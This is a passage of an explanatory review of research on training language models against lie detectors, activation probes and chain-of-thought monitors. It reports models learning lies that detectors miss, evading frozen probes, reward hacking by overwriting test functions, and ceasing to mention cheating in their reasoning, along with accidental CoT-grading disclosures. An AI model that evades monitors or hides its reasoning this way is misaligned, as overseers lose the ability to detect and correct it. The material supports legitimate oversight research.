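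| Training method | True positive rate | Average score of a lie | Pairs in which the label favours the lie | Lies told by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 23% | 15% |

The second and third numerical columns follow from the scoring rule, and the last comes from 100 test questions per model. Across many thresholds, models trained with GRPO, the on-policy algorithm from the random-reward experiments, lied in more than 85% of their answers when the lie detector's true positive rate was below roughly 70–75%.

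The calculation assumes that the model tells the same mix of lies as the dataset contains. The mix matters because some of the probe's misses are systematic rather than random. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of lie, and the probe always catches four of them and always misses the fifth. The average lie earns −0.4, but the fifth kind earns 2.

On-policy training can find the fifth kind. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to a question: six truthful ones, one lie the probe would catch and one it would miss. If the rewards match the labellers' scores, they average 0.875. The multiplier $\Psi$ is then +0.125 for each truthful answer, −1.875 for the caught lie and +1.125 for the missed one, so the next batch will contain more lies of the missed kind and fewer of the caught kind. After many updates the probe may catch almost none of the model's lies, even though it still catches 80%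 of those in the dataset. The penalty in the gradient routing experiments similarly led the model to replace a detected way of cheating with an undetected one.

### What the reward model can learn

This account does not yet explain why a 95% detector worked despite missing some lies. GRPO needs a score for every new answer, so Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers the labellers would prefer. The model being trained could exploit a gap in the detector only if the reward model had learned about that gap from the labelled pairs. A 95% detector misses lies in about 2,900 of the 58,500 pairs, compared with about 25,000 for a 57% detector.

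A more accurate reward model made honesty harder to achieve. The researchers trained it on the exact scores instead of the noisy preferences, so it learned directly whether the probe had caught each lie. Models trained with it became honest only when the probe's true positive rate was above about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model in the same comparison. The researchers give 70–75% for the ordinary reward model elsewhere, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

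The accurate reward model recognised nearly all lies, but it was worse at telling which ones the detector had missed. It identified about 35% of the missed lies as missed when the detector's true positive rate was 88%, and about 55% when the rate was 70%. With the same drop in true positive rate, the trained model's rate of lying jumped from about 25% to about 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's modest improvement fully explains this jump.

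The scoring rule suggests one reason for a sharp switch. If the reward model gives a lie a probability $u$ of escaping the probe, its expected score is

$$2u - (1-u) = 3u - 1$$

This exceeds the truth's score of 1 only when $u$ is above two thirds. A reward model that cannot distinguish the lies the probe misses from those it catches gives every lie the same $u$, equal to the share the probe misses, so the original break-even point applies. As the reward model gets better at distinguishing them, $u$ rises above two thirds for some lies. On-policy training then makes those lies more common in every batch, so a small change in the reward model could have a large effect on the final behaviour.

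### Learning from fixed pairs

DPO, or direct preference optimisation, needs no reward model and no fresh answers. For each stored pair, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right)$$

where $y_c$ is the preferred answer, $y_r$ the rejected one and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. Only those two answers count, as in any off-policy method.

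The stored pairs contain missed lies, so DPO could in principle learn what those lies have in common. But it trains on only one lie per question, which makes it hard to separate the features that made the probe miss a lie from those that fit the question. It more easily learns how often labellers favour lies in general. With an 82% detector, a model that lied at that rate would do so 23% of the time, not far from the 15% that DPO produced. With a 57% detector, it would lie 38% of the time, while the GRPO model lied 93% of the time.

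DPO did not guarantee honesty. *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary of the study by its authors, reports that DPO models lied about half as often as GRPO models on average, but still lied in up to 65% of answers with the weakest detectors. Exploration is a plausible explanation for the gap, but the experiment does not isolate its effect, because the methods differ in the source of the answers and only GRPO learns through a reward model.

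### The KL penalty

Before applying either method, Cundy and Gleave briefly trained the model to imitate the preferred answers. They used the resulting model, which remained fairly honest, as the reference model for the KL penalty. The original Llama model lied in about 22% of its answers, mostly when the conversation said that someone was forcing it to lie or when the lie was harmless.

With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, raising the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ from near 0 to 0.5 cut lying from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. With a detector that caught about 91%, raising $\beta$ made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model then had too few missed lies to learn from, so there was little for the penalty to restrain.

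The KL-penalised objective shows why the coefficient can matter so much. If training reached the exact optimum, the odds of a lie against the truth would be

$$\frac{\pi(\text{lie})}{\pi(\text{truth})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{lie})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{truth})}\; e^{(r_{\text{lie}}-r_{\text{truth}})/\beta}$$

Suppose 5% of the reference model's answers are lies that the probe would miss, the rest are truthful, and each lie earns one point more than the truth. At the optimum with $\beta$ at 0.5, the odds of lying rise about sevenfold, and lies make up 28% of answers. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds rise about 22,000-fold, and the model nearly always lies. Real training stops short of the optimum and a reward model's scale can differ, so these numbers only illustrate how steeply the rate of lying depends on $\beta$.

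The same penalty would preserve lying if the reference model lied. In models that reason in text before answering, it can also make the written reasoning less faithful.

Cundy and Gleave recommend using a lie detector in labelling only if it catches more than 90% of lies on the relevant kind of data. They also advise off-policy training, a strong KL penalty towards a trusted, honest model, and a held-out monitor to check for evasion. Some of this advice conflicts with common practice. As they acknowledge, on-policy methods generally perform better, and developers of reasoning models have been using increasingly weak KL penalties.

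The held-out monitor could be the same detector with a lower threshold. Most lies from the model trained with the 57% detector scored below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught those lies, with more false alarms. This works less well for a mostly honest model. The DPO model's answers also had raised scores, although 85% of them were truthful, so a lower threshold would have flagged many honest answers.

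### Larger models

Cundy and Gleave found no clear effect of size in models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Larger models give clearer signals to a probe, but a larger reward model might also learn the probe's gaps from fewer examples. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of size in Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. Cundy and Gleave both took part, so this is a replication by the same group. The study used only on-policy training and adjusted the KL coefficient automatically, so that models of every size could move about equally far from their reference models.

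The main measure was the share of all answers that were lies and scored below a fixed, strict threshold. With a detector that caught 99% of lies in the dataset, this share fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The decline with size was robust when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, but weaker below that. The largest model had only one run per setting.

Larger reward models learned the labellers' preference for undetected lies better, at least when the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer. Lying still declined with model size because the larger models had started out more honest. Before this training, the smallest models lied in about 80% of answers and the largest in fewer than 20%. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested how well the final rate of undetected lies was predicted by how strongly the reward model favoured such lies and by how often the reference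 model already told them. In 12 of 14 sets of runs, they found no significant difference between the two effects. The improvement with size therefore comes partly from the starting models' honesty, not only from better detectors.

The switch from honesty to lying was also more gradual than in 2025. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the most likely causes are their control of the KL penalty and a shorter training period for the reward model. But the results barely changed when they repeated the Llama runs with a fixed KL coefficient, so the reward model's shorter training is the more likely cause.

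The studies' results differ partly because they measured deception differently. The 2025 judge had to class each answer as truthful or deceptive, and it often classed answers that misled by omission as truthful. A stricter judge classed 74% of one 8-billion-parameter model's answers as deceptive, compared with 57.5% for the older judge. A human who reviewed the 33 disagreements without seeing either verdict agreed with the stricter judge on 28. The 2025 figures for deceptive models are therefore probably too low.

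Hollinsworth and colleagues also checked whether they had missed anything by reading the original model's activations. They fitted new probes to the activations of the trained 8- and 70-billion-weight models and measured the same rates of undetected lying, within the margin of error.

### False alarms and missed categories

A high true positive rate is practical only if the detector rarely flags honest answers, and how often it does so depends on the data used to fit it. At a true positive rate of 90%, a probe fitted on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest answers for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen. Hollinsworth and colleagues then tried probes fitted on other collections of true and false statements. With the threshold lowered to catch as many lies, these probes wrongly flagged 3.7–14% of honest answers for Llama and 43–67% for Qwen. Experts would then have to review so many honest answers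 that the scheme would save little.

Fitting the probe on text by other models caused a similar problem. The researchers replaced the stored answers with ones the 8-billion-weight Llama model wrote itself. On these answers, when set to catch a high share of lies, the old probe also flagged more than half of the truthful answers. A probe fitted on the model's own answers avoided most of these false alarms.

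A cheaper version of the scheme, SOLiD-Defer, removes the experts from this stage and automatically gives every flagged answer a score of −1. Honest answers are therefore penalised when the probe wrongly flags them. In an extreme case, the best strategy would be to tell the truth in a way that avoids the probe. In the 2025 experiments, one model trained this way with a 95% detector lied far more than expected, and Cundy and Gleave suspected that the false alarms had revealed information about the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues could not reproduce this result. In their experiments, SOLiD-Defer matched the full scheme even when the probe flagged about half of the honest answers. They suggest, but did not test, that plainly honest answers still scored better on average than doubtful ones.

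Categories of lie that the probe misses are harder to notice. To collect lies written by the models themselves, Hollinsworth and colleagues usually instructed them to deceive, but the models sometimes lied without being told to. The probe scored an instructed lie as more deceptive than the truthful answer to the same question in 90–100% of cases. It did so for spontaneous lies in 53–72% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. At the threshold used, it flagged 9% of the 8-billion-parameter model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the 70-billion-parameter model's.

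Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the probe is broken, because the spontaneous lies were subtle and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. But a cheap labeller is most likely to accept subtle lies. At a catch rate of 9%, a lie would score 1.73 on average under the scoring rule, comfortably more than the truth. A detector can therefore have a very high true positive rate on a test set made up mostly of instructed lies and still let lying score higher than telling the truth.

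In both studies, the simulated labellers followed a fixed rule and every pair contained a truthful answer and a lie, whereas real labellers often compare two honest answers of different quality. DolusChat doesn't measure quality, so it can't show whether the honest models were also useful. The relevant facts were always in the conversation, so a monitor that read the text could have spotted the lies, probably better than the probe did. The starting models had also already learned to be fairly honest, which made the KL penalty more protective than it would be for a model that already tended to lie undetected.

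## Training on probes: fixed and refitted

In the lie-detector experiments, the probe affected training only by changing which answers the labellers preferred. Developers can also put a probe's score directly into the loss. Gradients then flow from the score back through the activations to the weights, as they do for the concept loss in a jointly trained bottleneck model, and each update moves the activations in a direction that lowers the score.

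*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, used this kind of loss as the only safety training for three language models. Two of them readily comply with harmful requests, Mistral 7B Instruct because it never learned to refuse, and Llama 3 8B Instruct because the researchers had removed the internal direction that triggers refusals. The third, the reasoning model Qwen3-14B, often contradicts its own stated beliefs when a prompt puts pressure on it, so the researchers trained it for honesty.

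### One update with each kind of probe

The simplest probe in the study gives every token of an answer a score $z = w\cdot h + b$, and a score above 0 counts as harmful. The researchers fitted it to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from an existing dataset. They then trained the model to minimise

$$L = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\max\big(0,\ 1+z(h_t)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi\big)$$

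where $T$ is the set of tokens in the model's own new answers. The first term is a hinge loss. A token that scores 2 adds 3 to the sum, one that scores −0.5 adds 0.5, and one at −1 or below adds nothing. The second term is a KL penalty, but it covers only a fixed pool of ordinary requests and answers. It protects the model's general abilities and hardly restrains how it responds to harmful requests.

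Each round of training for harmlessness went as follows:

1. The current model answers eight harmful and eight harmless requests.
2. The probe scores every token of those answers from the activations at layer 19.
3. An update changes a small set of added weights to lower the loss. The probe stays fixed during this step.
4. With a frozen probe, the round ends there. With a continuously updated probe, the researchers run the 1,500 stored answers through the changed model and train the probe on the new activations for another 2,000 steps, starting from its current weights.

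There were 50 such rounds for harmlessness. Honesty took up to 30, with probes on 16 layers at once.

The gradient of the hinge loss with respect to an activation is $w$ wherever the score is above −1, so the update pushes activations in the direction $-w$. The model can eliminate the loss from a frozen probe by adding the same vector to all its activations. Suppose harmful answers score 2 on average and harmless ones −2, and the added vector lowers every score by 3. Harmful answers then score −1 on average and harmless ones −5. The loss is now zero, but the two groups are as far apart as before, and the model may still be writing the same harmful text.

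Refitting the probe to the stored answers cancels this shift. Raising $b$ by 3 is enough to return their scores to 2 and −2, and the next harmful answer again adds 3 per token to the loss. Shifting all the activations together therefore lowers the loss only until the probe is refitted. The loss stays low only if the model's new answers produce activations like those of the harmless stored answers, and the most direct way to achieve that is to write harmless answers.

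The measurements fit this explanation well. With a frozen probe, scores fell for both harmful and harmless answers until the harmful average crossed zero, but the two groups remained separable. Updated probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training, so the original direction ended up being of little use for telling the groups apart.

Probe scores can also drift when training doesn't target the probe. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fitted a probe to distinguish problems with a derivable answer from problems without one, then trained the model by reinforcement learning with no probe in the reward. In ten of the runs, the original probe still ranked the two kinds of problem well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But the average score of the underivable problems had risen to between +2 and +13, above the original threshold of zero, so the probe would have misclassified most of them.

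### Harmfulness and honesty after training

The researchers measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a score from 0 to 1 for how far an answer gives real help with a harmful request. With frozen probes, the probe loss went to zero while this score stayed above 0.40 on 100 test requests, for both models and every type of probe. With updated probes it fell sharply. For each run, the researchers then picked the least harmful version of the model that kept at least 95% of its general ability, and tested it on 40 different requests:

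| Training | Mistral | Llama without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| One probe, refitted from scratch each round | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Sixteen probes, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Sixteen probes, updated | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Sixteen probes, refitted from scratch each round | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| DPO on 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.52 |

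The sixteen probes together flag a token if any one of them scores it above zero. They use non-linear features of the activations, so the boundary around harmless text is curved. But the type of probe mattered far less than whether the researchers refitted it. The last row shows the result of ordinary preference training on the same kind of data. On Mistral, DPO needed 5,000 pairs to reach a similar balance of harmlessness and general ability.

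Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, found a similarly weak effect with frozen probes. They trained Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, on toxic internet comments and added a penalty proportional to the probability of toxicity that a frozen probe assigned. Training raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it, a difference of three replies in a test of 100. Increasing the weight of the penalty up to a thousandfold did not reliably help. Across three ways of combining ten probes, the share ranged from 32% to 42%, compared with 40% without a penalty in that set of runs.

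The MASK benchmark tests honesty by first asking a model plainly what it believes and then pressuring it to say something else. An answer counts as honest if it doesn't contradict the stated belief. Qwen3-14B was honest on 47% of 100 items before training. Training with updated probes raised this to 63% for a single linear probe, 70% for the sixteen non-linear probes and 75% for a set of linear probes, and the model kept its general ability.

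These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose which version to report, from up to 30 candidates per run, by its score on the same 100 items. With 100 items, the standard error of each figure is about five points. The gains also varied by type of item. With the single probe, honesty rose from 17% to 50% on requests for disinformation but stayed at 60% on questions about statistics. The comparison between frozen and updated probes covers only harmfulness.

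### Harmless answers without refusals

The models trained with updated probes scored low on harmfulness, but explicit refusals made up at most 1% of their responses, so the low scores don't show that they had learned to recognise harmful requests and decline them. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model explained that a "bomb" in cooking is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. It answered a request about counterfeit money with reflections on the beauty of nature, and a request for a fake customer review strategy with a list of bare numbers from 1 to 61. Other answers appeared to comply but left out or invented all the important content, such as a program whose functions don't exist. A large share of responses, particularly from Mistral, were broken text.

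This happens because the probe loss penalizes what the model should avoid without specifying what it should do instead. A clear refusal, a fajita recipe and a string of digits all have zero loss if their tokens score below −1. DPO, by contrast, raises the probability of a particular preferred answer. The KL penalty could have kept the text coherent, but it applied only to ordinary requests, where the models did remain usable. They refused at most 6% of 250 safe requests that sound dangerous.

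Two further tests examined what training with updated probes had changed. In the first, the researchers removed refusal directions from the trained models, and harmfulness changed by no more than 0.07. The same procedure raised harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.76 in the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose safety depends on refusing, so the trained models' new behaviour evidently relied on something else. In the second, further training on just 400 ordinary, harmless conversations raised the harmfulness of the Llama model trained with sixteen updated probes from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama Instruct stayed at about 0.12. A lasting disposition to avoid harm should have survived training unrelated to harm. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that the added weights were a small change that any later training could override.

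The honesty results come closer to what the designers wanted. Qwen's answers stayed coherent and on topic. When asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers and suppressed documents, while the trained model replied that the fossil evidence was overwhelming. In another item, the model played a church's public relations assistant and had to answer only yes or no to whether members had targeted critics. The original model answered "No", while the trained model answered "yes", which was also the answer both models gave when asked plainly.

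One plausible reason for the contrast is that Qwen already had the structure it needed. It had learned the facts and could state them, so training only had to make it do so under pressure, much as weak labels drew out abilities from pretraining. The other two models had no working refusal behavior to draw out. But the honesty experiment also applied the loss to sixteen layers instead of one, used a larger model that generated reasoning before answering, and had a KL penalty that used the model's own earlier answers.

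The study also tested resistance to two standard attacks that try to force a harmful answer. The models trained with sixteen updated probes scored at most 0.07 under either attack. But neither attack was designed with probe training in mind, and earlier work has shown that attacks built to defeat activation-based defences can succeed. The models were also small by current standards, with 7 to 14 billion weights, and training was short. The researchers therefore call the results a proof of concept.

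### Probes that score text without steering activations

Several other projects have trained or selected with a fixed probe and had more success than the Zurich and Tübingen study had with its frozen probes. All of them used the probe's score to choose between outputs or reward them, and none passed gradients from the probe back to the model's activations.

The earliest is by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, and reward models trained on human preferences can encourage it. Papadatos and Freedman fitted a probe to the activations of a reward model as it read sycophantic and neutral answers, about 400 in all. The probe classified 94% of new examples correctly. They then subtracted its score $S$ from the original reward $R$:

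$$\hat R = R - \lambda S$$

They set $\lambda$ so that the probe's term varied three-quarters as much between answers as the reward did. For each of 300 poems, a separate language model wrote up to 32 comments, and they kept the one with the highest $\hat R$.

Sycophancy was measured as the gap between how often comments became more positive when the user claimed to like the poem and how often they did when the user claimed to dislike it. For Starling-LM, another chat model, the rates were 70% and 7%, a gap of 63 points. Selecting comments by the original reward widened the gap as the number of candidates grew, while selecting by $\hat R$ narrowed it. With a second reward model, selecting by the original reward reduced sycophancy, and adding the penalty reduced it further.

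The weights of the model that wrote the comments didn't change, so it could not adapt to the probe. Selection is also weak pressure. Keeping the best of 32 samples can make any given answer at most 32 times more likely, so a very rare answer that fooled the probe would remain rare.

Wehner and Fritz also used a probe to choose between answers, but they then trained the model on those choices with DPO. Gemma-3-1B wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. For each comment, they used the reply with the lowest probe score as the preferred answer and the one with the highest score as the rejected answer. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, or to 15% with the average of ten probes. Pairs chosen by an ordinary text classifier reduced it to 11%. Wehner and Fritz hadn't expected the probe to do better than the classifier, because toxicity is easy to spot in text.

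Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, went further and used probes as the reward in 360 steps of reinforcement learning. Their aim was to reduce hallucinations, meaning false claims that a model presents as fact. Checking such claims properly requires a strong model with web search. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro do this for a limited set of answers, and fitted probes to the activations of Gemma-3-12B-IT to predict its verdicts. The resulting system works in stages:

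1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is a hallucination.
2. When a claim looks doubtful, the model is prompted to keep, retract or correct it.
3. During training, further probes score the retraction or correction, and that score becomes part of the reward. A language model also checks that the text is readable and on topic.

The reward probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text. As in the lie-detector experiments, the trained model can therefore change its score only by changing its text. The uniform shift that defeated the frozen probes would not help here.

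The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from a change in how the model first answers. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the original model already reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%. The trained model's answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't improve simply by claiming less. Probe rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, while Gemini would have cost an estimated $344,000. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the task was easier for the model than fooling the probes, but accept that more training might change this.

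*Steering RL Training* shows that a fixed probe can work as a penalty even when it is not very accurate. Qwen3-4B was trained with reinforcement learning on programming problems where it could earn full reward by overwriting the function that tested its code. Without a penalty, it used this exploit in 79% of test answers. When answers flagged by a probe were penalized, none of the three runs learned the exploit and the rate was 0%, although the probe was right only about 80% of the time during training. The penalty was also tested with a simulated monitor, whose verdicts were flipped often enough to make it right 90% of the time. One of those three runs learned the exploit, and the average rate was 15%. The researchers suggest that the probe may respond to early signs of the exploit as well as to the exploit itself.

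So a fixed probe won't necessarily fail. When its score is used as a reward, training can strengthen an exploit only after the model has come across one, whereas the hinge loss gives a direction for changing the model at every update. Longer or stronger training may still find exploits. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that models can learn to evade even very accurate monitors, and that monitors which reveal more information during training suppress reward hacking better but are evaded more often.

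### Whether the concepts stay readable

If training against a probe made the property itself unreadable, developers would lose a way of checking the model afterwards. Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, guessed in February 2026 that regularly refitting the probe was especially risky for this reason. He expected refitting to make training more effective but also to produce models that are hard to probe. After training against a frozen probe, he thought a new probe would probably still work.

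*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* supports most of this guess but not the main worry behind it. After models were trained against frozen probes, new linear probes separated harmful from harmless answers with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models. But the range was the same after training against updated probes. New probes for dishonesty reached 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. In one answer, the trained Llama model turned a harmful request into a harmless dessert recipe, and a new probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb".

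The hinge loss may be one reason why refitting did so little damage. If training made harmful and harmless text indistinguishable to the probe, a refitted probe could do no better than give every token the same score, anywhere between −1 and 1. At a score of 0, the model would incur a loss of 1 on every token, even in harmless answers. If the probe can still tell the two kinds of text apart, the model can reduce its loss to zero by writing harmless text.

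There are some signs of damage, though. The figures above are for whichever layer was easiest to read. When the researchers refitted the probe from scratch every round, which is closest to what Nanda had in mind, some later layers became harder to read. On the MASK items, AUROC was already low for the original Qwen model, at 0.73, and fell to 0.69 for the version trained with sixteen probes. The main test also used stored answers that the trained model had not written, so it shows that the model still represents harm in text it reads, but not that a probe would catch the model's own harmful answers. Nanda's guess could still hold for longer training, since 50 updates to a small set of added weights may be too few to reorganise a model's representations.

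Wehner and Fritz found a similar pattern with probes that read the model's activations as it generated replies. After the model was trained on toxic comments, new probes reached an AUROC of 0.957 to 0.973 with the frozen-probe penalty and 0.958 without it. After DPO, new probes reached 0.926 when one probe had chosen the preference pairs and 0.992 when ten had, but only 0.770 when the text classifier had. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model to prefer the answers a probe favours creates an incentive to keep the features that the probe reads. They ran each condition only once and describe the results as noisy, so the advantage over the classifier needs to be replicated.

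In *Features as Rewards*, the original reward probes worked on the trained model without refitting. Prasad and colleagues had the trained model write 32 candidate corrections and used the probes to choose the best. The share of successful corrections was essentially the same whether the probes read the activations of the trained model or those of the frozen original. One would expect this if training did not push the model to change its activations, since the reward came from the frozen original. However, *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* found that training against one monitor can sometimes weaken others kept out of training.

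A small experiment tried to use the same kind of loss to improve readability. In *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique*, a researcher fitted a linear probe to Llama 3.1 8B's activations in role-play scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie. The researcher then trained the model to lower the probe's classification error, which rewards it for making its activations differ more between lies and honest answers. The training included a KL penalty, without which the model quickly lost the ability to write coherent text.

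The probe became better at detecting lies in held-out role-play scenarios, but worse at detecting deception prompted in other ways, such as instructions to answer factual questions dishonestly. Halving the rank of the added weight matrices from 64 to 32 recovered some of that loss but never all of it. The model might have strengthened a real sign of one kind of deception, or a feature that happened to accompany lies in the role-play data. The researcher thought the second explanation five times as likely.

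## When the reward sees the chain of thought

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Developers can have another language model monitor this text, the chain of thought (CoT), and flag any cheating it describes. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning or activations. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when a flag also lowered the reward, the model cheated somewhat less but stopped mentioning the remaining cheating in its reasoning, so the monitor missed almost all of it.

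Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), whose work *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) summarises, offer a way to predict this. They split the reward into a part that depends on the answer $y$ and a part that depends on the reasoning $c$:

$$R = R_{\text{out}}(y) + R_{\text{cot}}(c)$$

The two parts of the reward conflict if reasoning that scores well on $R_{\text{cot}}$ cannot describe the work needed to score well on $R_{\text{out}}$. Suppose cheating earns 1, an honest attempt at a hard problem earns 0.1 on average, and reasoning that mentions cheating loses 1. Cheating that the reasoning mentions then earns 0, less than an honest attempt, but cheating without mentioning it still earns 1. A reward for correct grammar in the reasoning would not create this conflict.

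### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI applied that pressure deliberately. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had accidentally exposed the chain of thought to the reward while training models they later released. The disclosures form a rough natural experiment on the effects of different amounts of pressure, which depend on how many samples were exposed and how much the reasoning changed their rewards.

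Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that a technical error exposed the chain of thought to reward code in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes came from computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. The reward code sometimes included reward models trained on preferences. The same error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

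Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. On SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a side task unnoticed, the success rate in transcripts with long chains of thought rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets. But the cause of the rise is unclear, because Mythos Preview is much more capable than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and the error affected that model too.

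Another test was more reassuring. Mythos Preview did just as well on mathematics problems when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning, so it was not relying on a code in the exact wording, unlike CycleGAN, which relied on faint differences between pixels. However, a paraphrase test can't detect reasoning that a model leaves out.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes an earlier error that exposed the chain of thought to the reward code in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning had also been open to grading, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. The essay argues that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the 8% error, since the chance of seeing at least one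 exposed sample would have been over 99.9%. With only 0.01% of samples exposed, that chance would have been about 1%, so small exposures need automated checks, such as changing only the reasoning and seeing whether the reward changes.

The same essay praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but in May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders, language models whose scores fed into the reward, had been able to read the reasoning of the models in training. It discovered this by scanning its earlier training runs with a system it had built to detect this kind of mistake. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete records of attempts at a task).

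Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI's investigation found no clear loss of monitorability. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, which did not affect the score, but did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking. In further experiments, OpenAI deliberately put pressure on the chain of thought, and the various amounts of training it tried were not enough to change the properties it measured. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples than the accident had in any released model.

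### Effects too rare for the score

Redwood Research saw a draft of OpenAI's account before publication, and OpenAI revised it in response to the group's most important criticisms. In its review, Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI. News of the exposure alone would have raised concern about deploying these models, and the review's author estimates that the evidence removes 80% of that added concern. A large effect would have shown up in the graders' scores or in the monitorability score, though a small or unusual one might not have.

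The comparison of graders was fairly coarse. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders without the reasoning agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. If two graders without the reasoning disagree 3% of the time, as Redwood Research thinks plausible, the comparison could easily miss a 1% disagreement caused by reading the reasoning.

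Training can pick up effects that such a comparison misses, because it adds up small differences over many samples. Suppose mentioning some topic lowers the reward by 0.01 on average, and other factors make the reward vary with a standard deviation of 1. In a check of 2,500 samples, the standard error is 0.02, twice the size of the effect. Over a million samples, the effect adds up to 10,000, while the random variation adds up to about 1,000.

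The monitorability score has a different weakness. The score comes from tests that OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced. Some add a hint to a question and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint influenced the answer. Others use problems with only a few known ways to reach the solution, or coding tasks that should be impossible to pass without cheating.

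Redwood Research found no major fault in the method, but other researchers have found problems with the public tests. When they tried the hint test on three open-weight models, the hint had a strong enough effect to count in only 16–24% of problems from two datasets and 3–5% from a third. Some of the "impossible" coding tasks also had honest solutions. Even a perfect version of these tests would not show whether a model had stopped mentioning something it used to mention once in a thousand attempts.

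In a hypothetical example from the review, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the reward only for those. Since 1.5% of all trajectories were affected, that would be 1.5 in every 100,000 (the review's figure of 1.5e-4 is ten times too high). The model could learn not to mention such goals while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore its monitorability score, stayed the same.

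That tiny share may still be a lot of training. Redwood Research guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, so 1.5 in 100,000 would be 150 million tokens. The review argues that even this share could exceed the reinforcement learning in almost all published research on how quickly training damages monitorability. But it uses the misprinted figure for that comparison, so the margin is a tenth of what it assumes.

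OpenAI's deliberate experiments answer part of this objection. The review finds them compelling for the kind of property they tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But a model might need much less training to stop mentioning rare bad intentions than to change its general tone. OpenAI staff told Redwood Research that they thought this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. The review estimates about a 3% chance that the exposure suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or of something similarly worrying.

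Even then, if the model attempted something harmful that took planning, its reasoning would probably reveal it. Developers would mainly lose earlier evidence that the model had such goals. If they train later models on its outputs, those models' reasoning could also lack this evidence.

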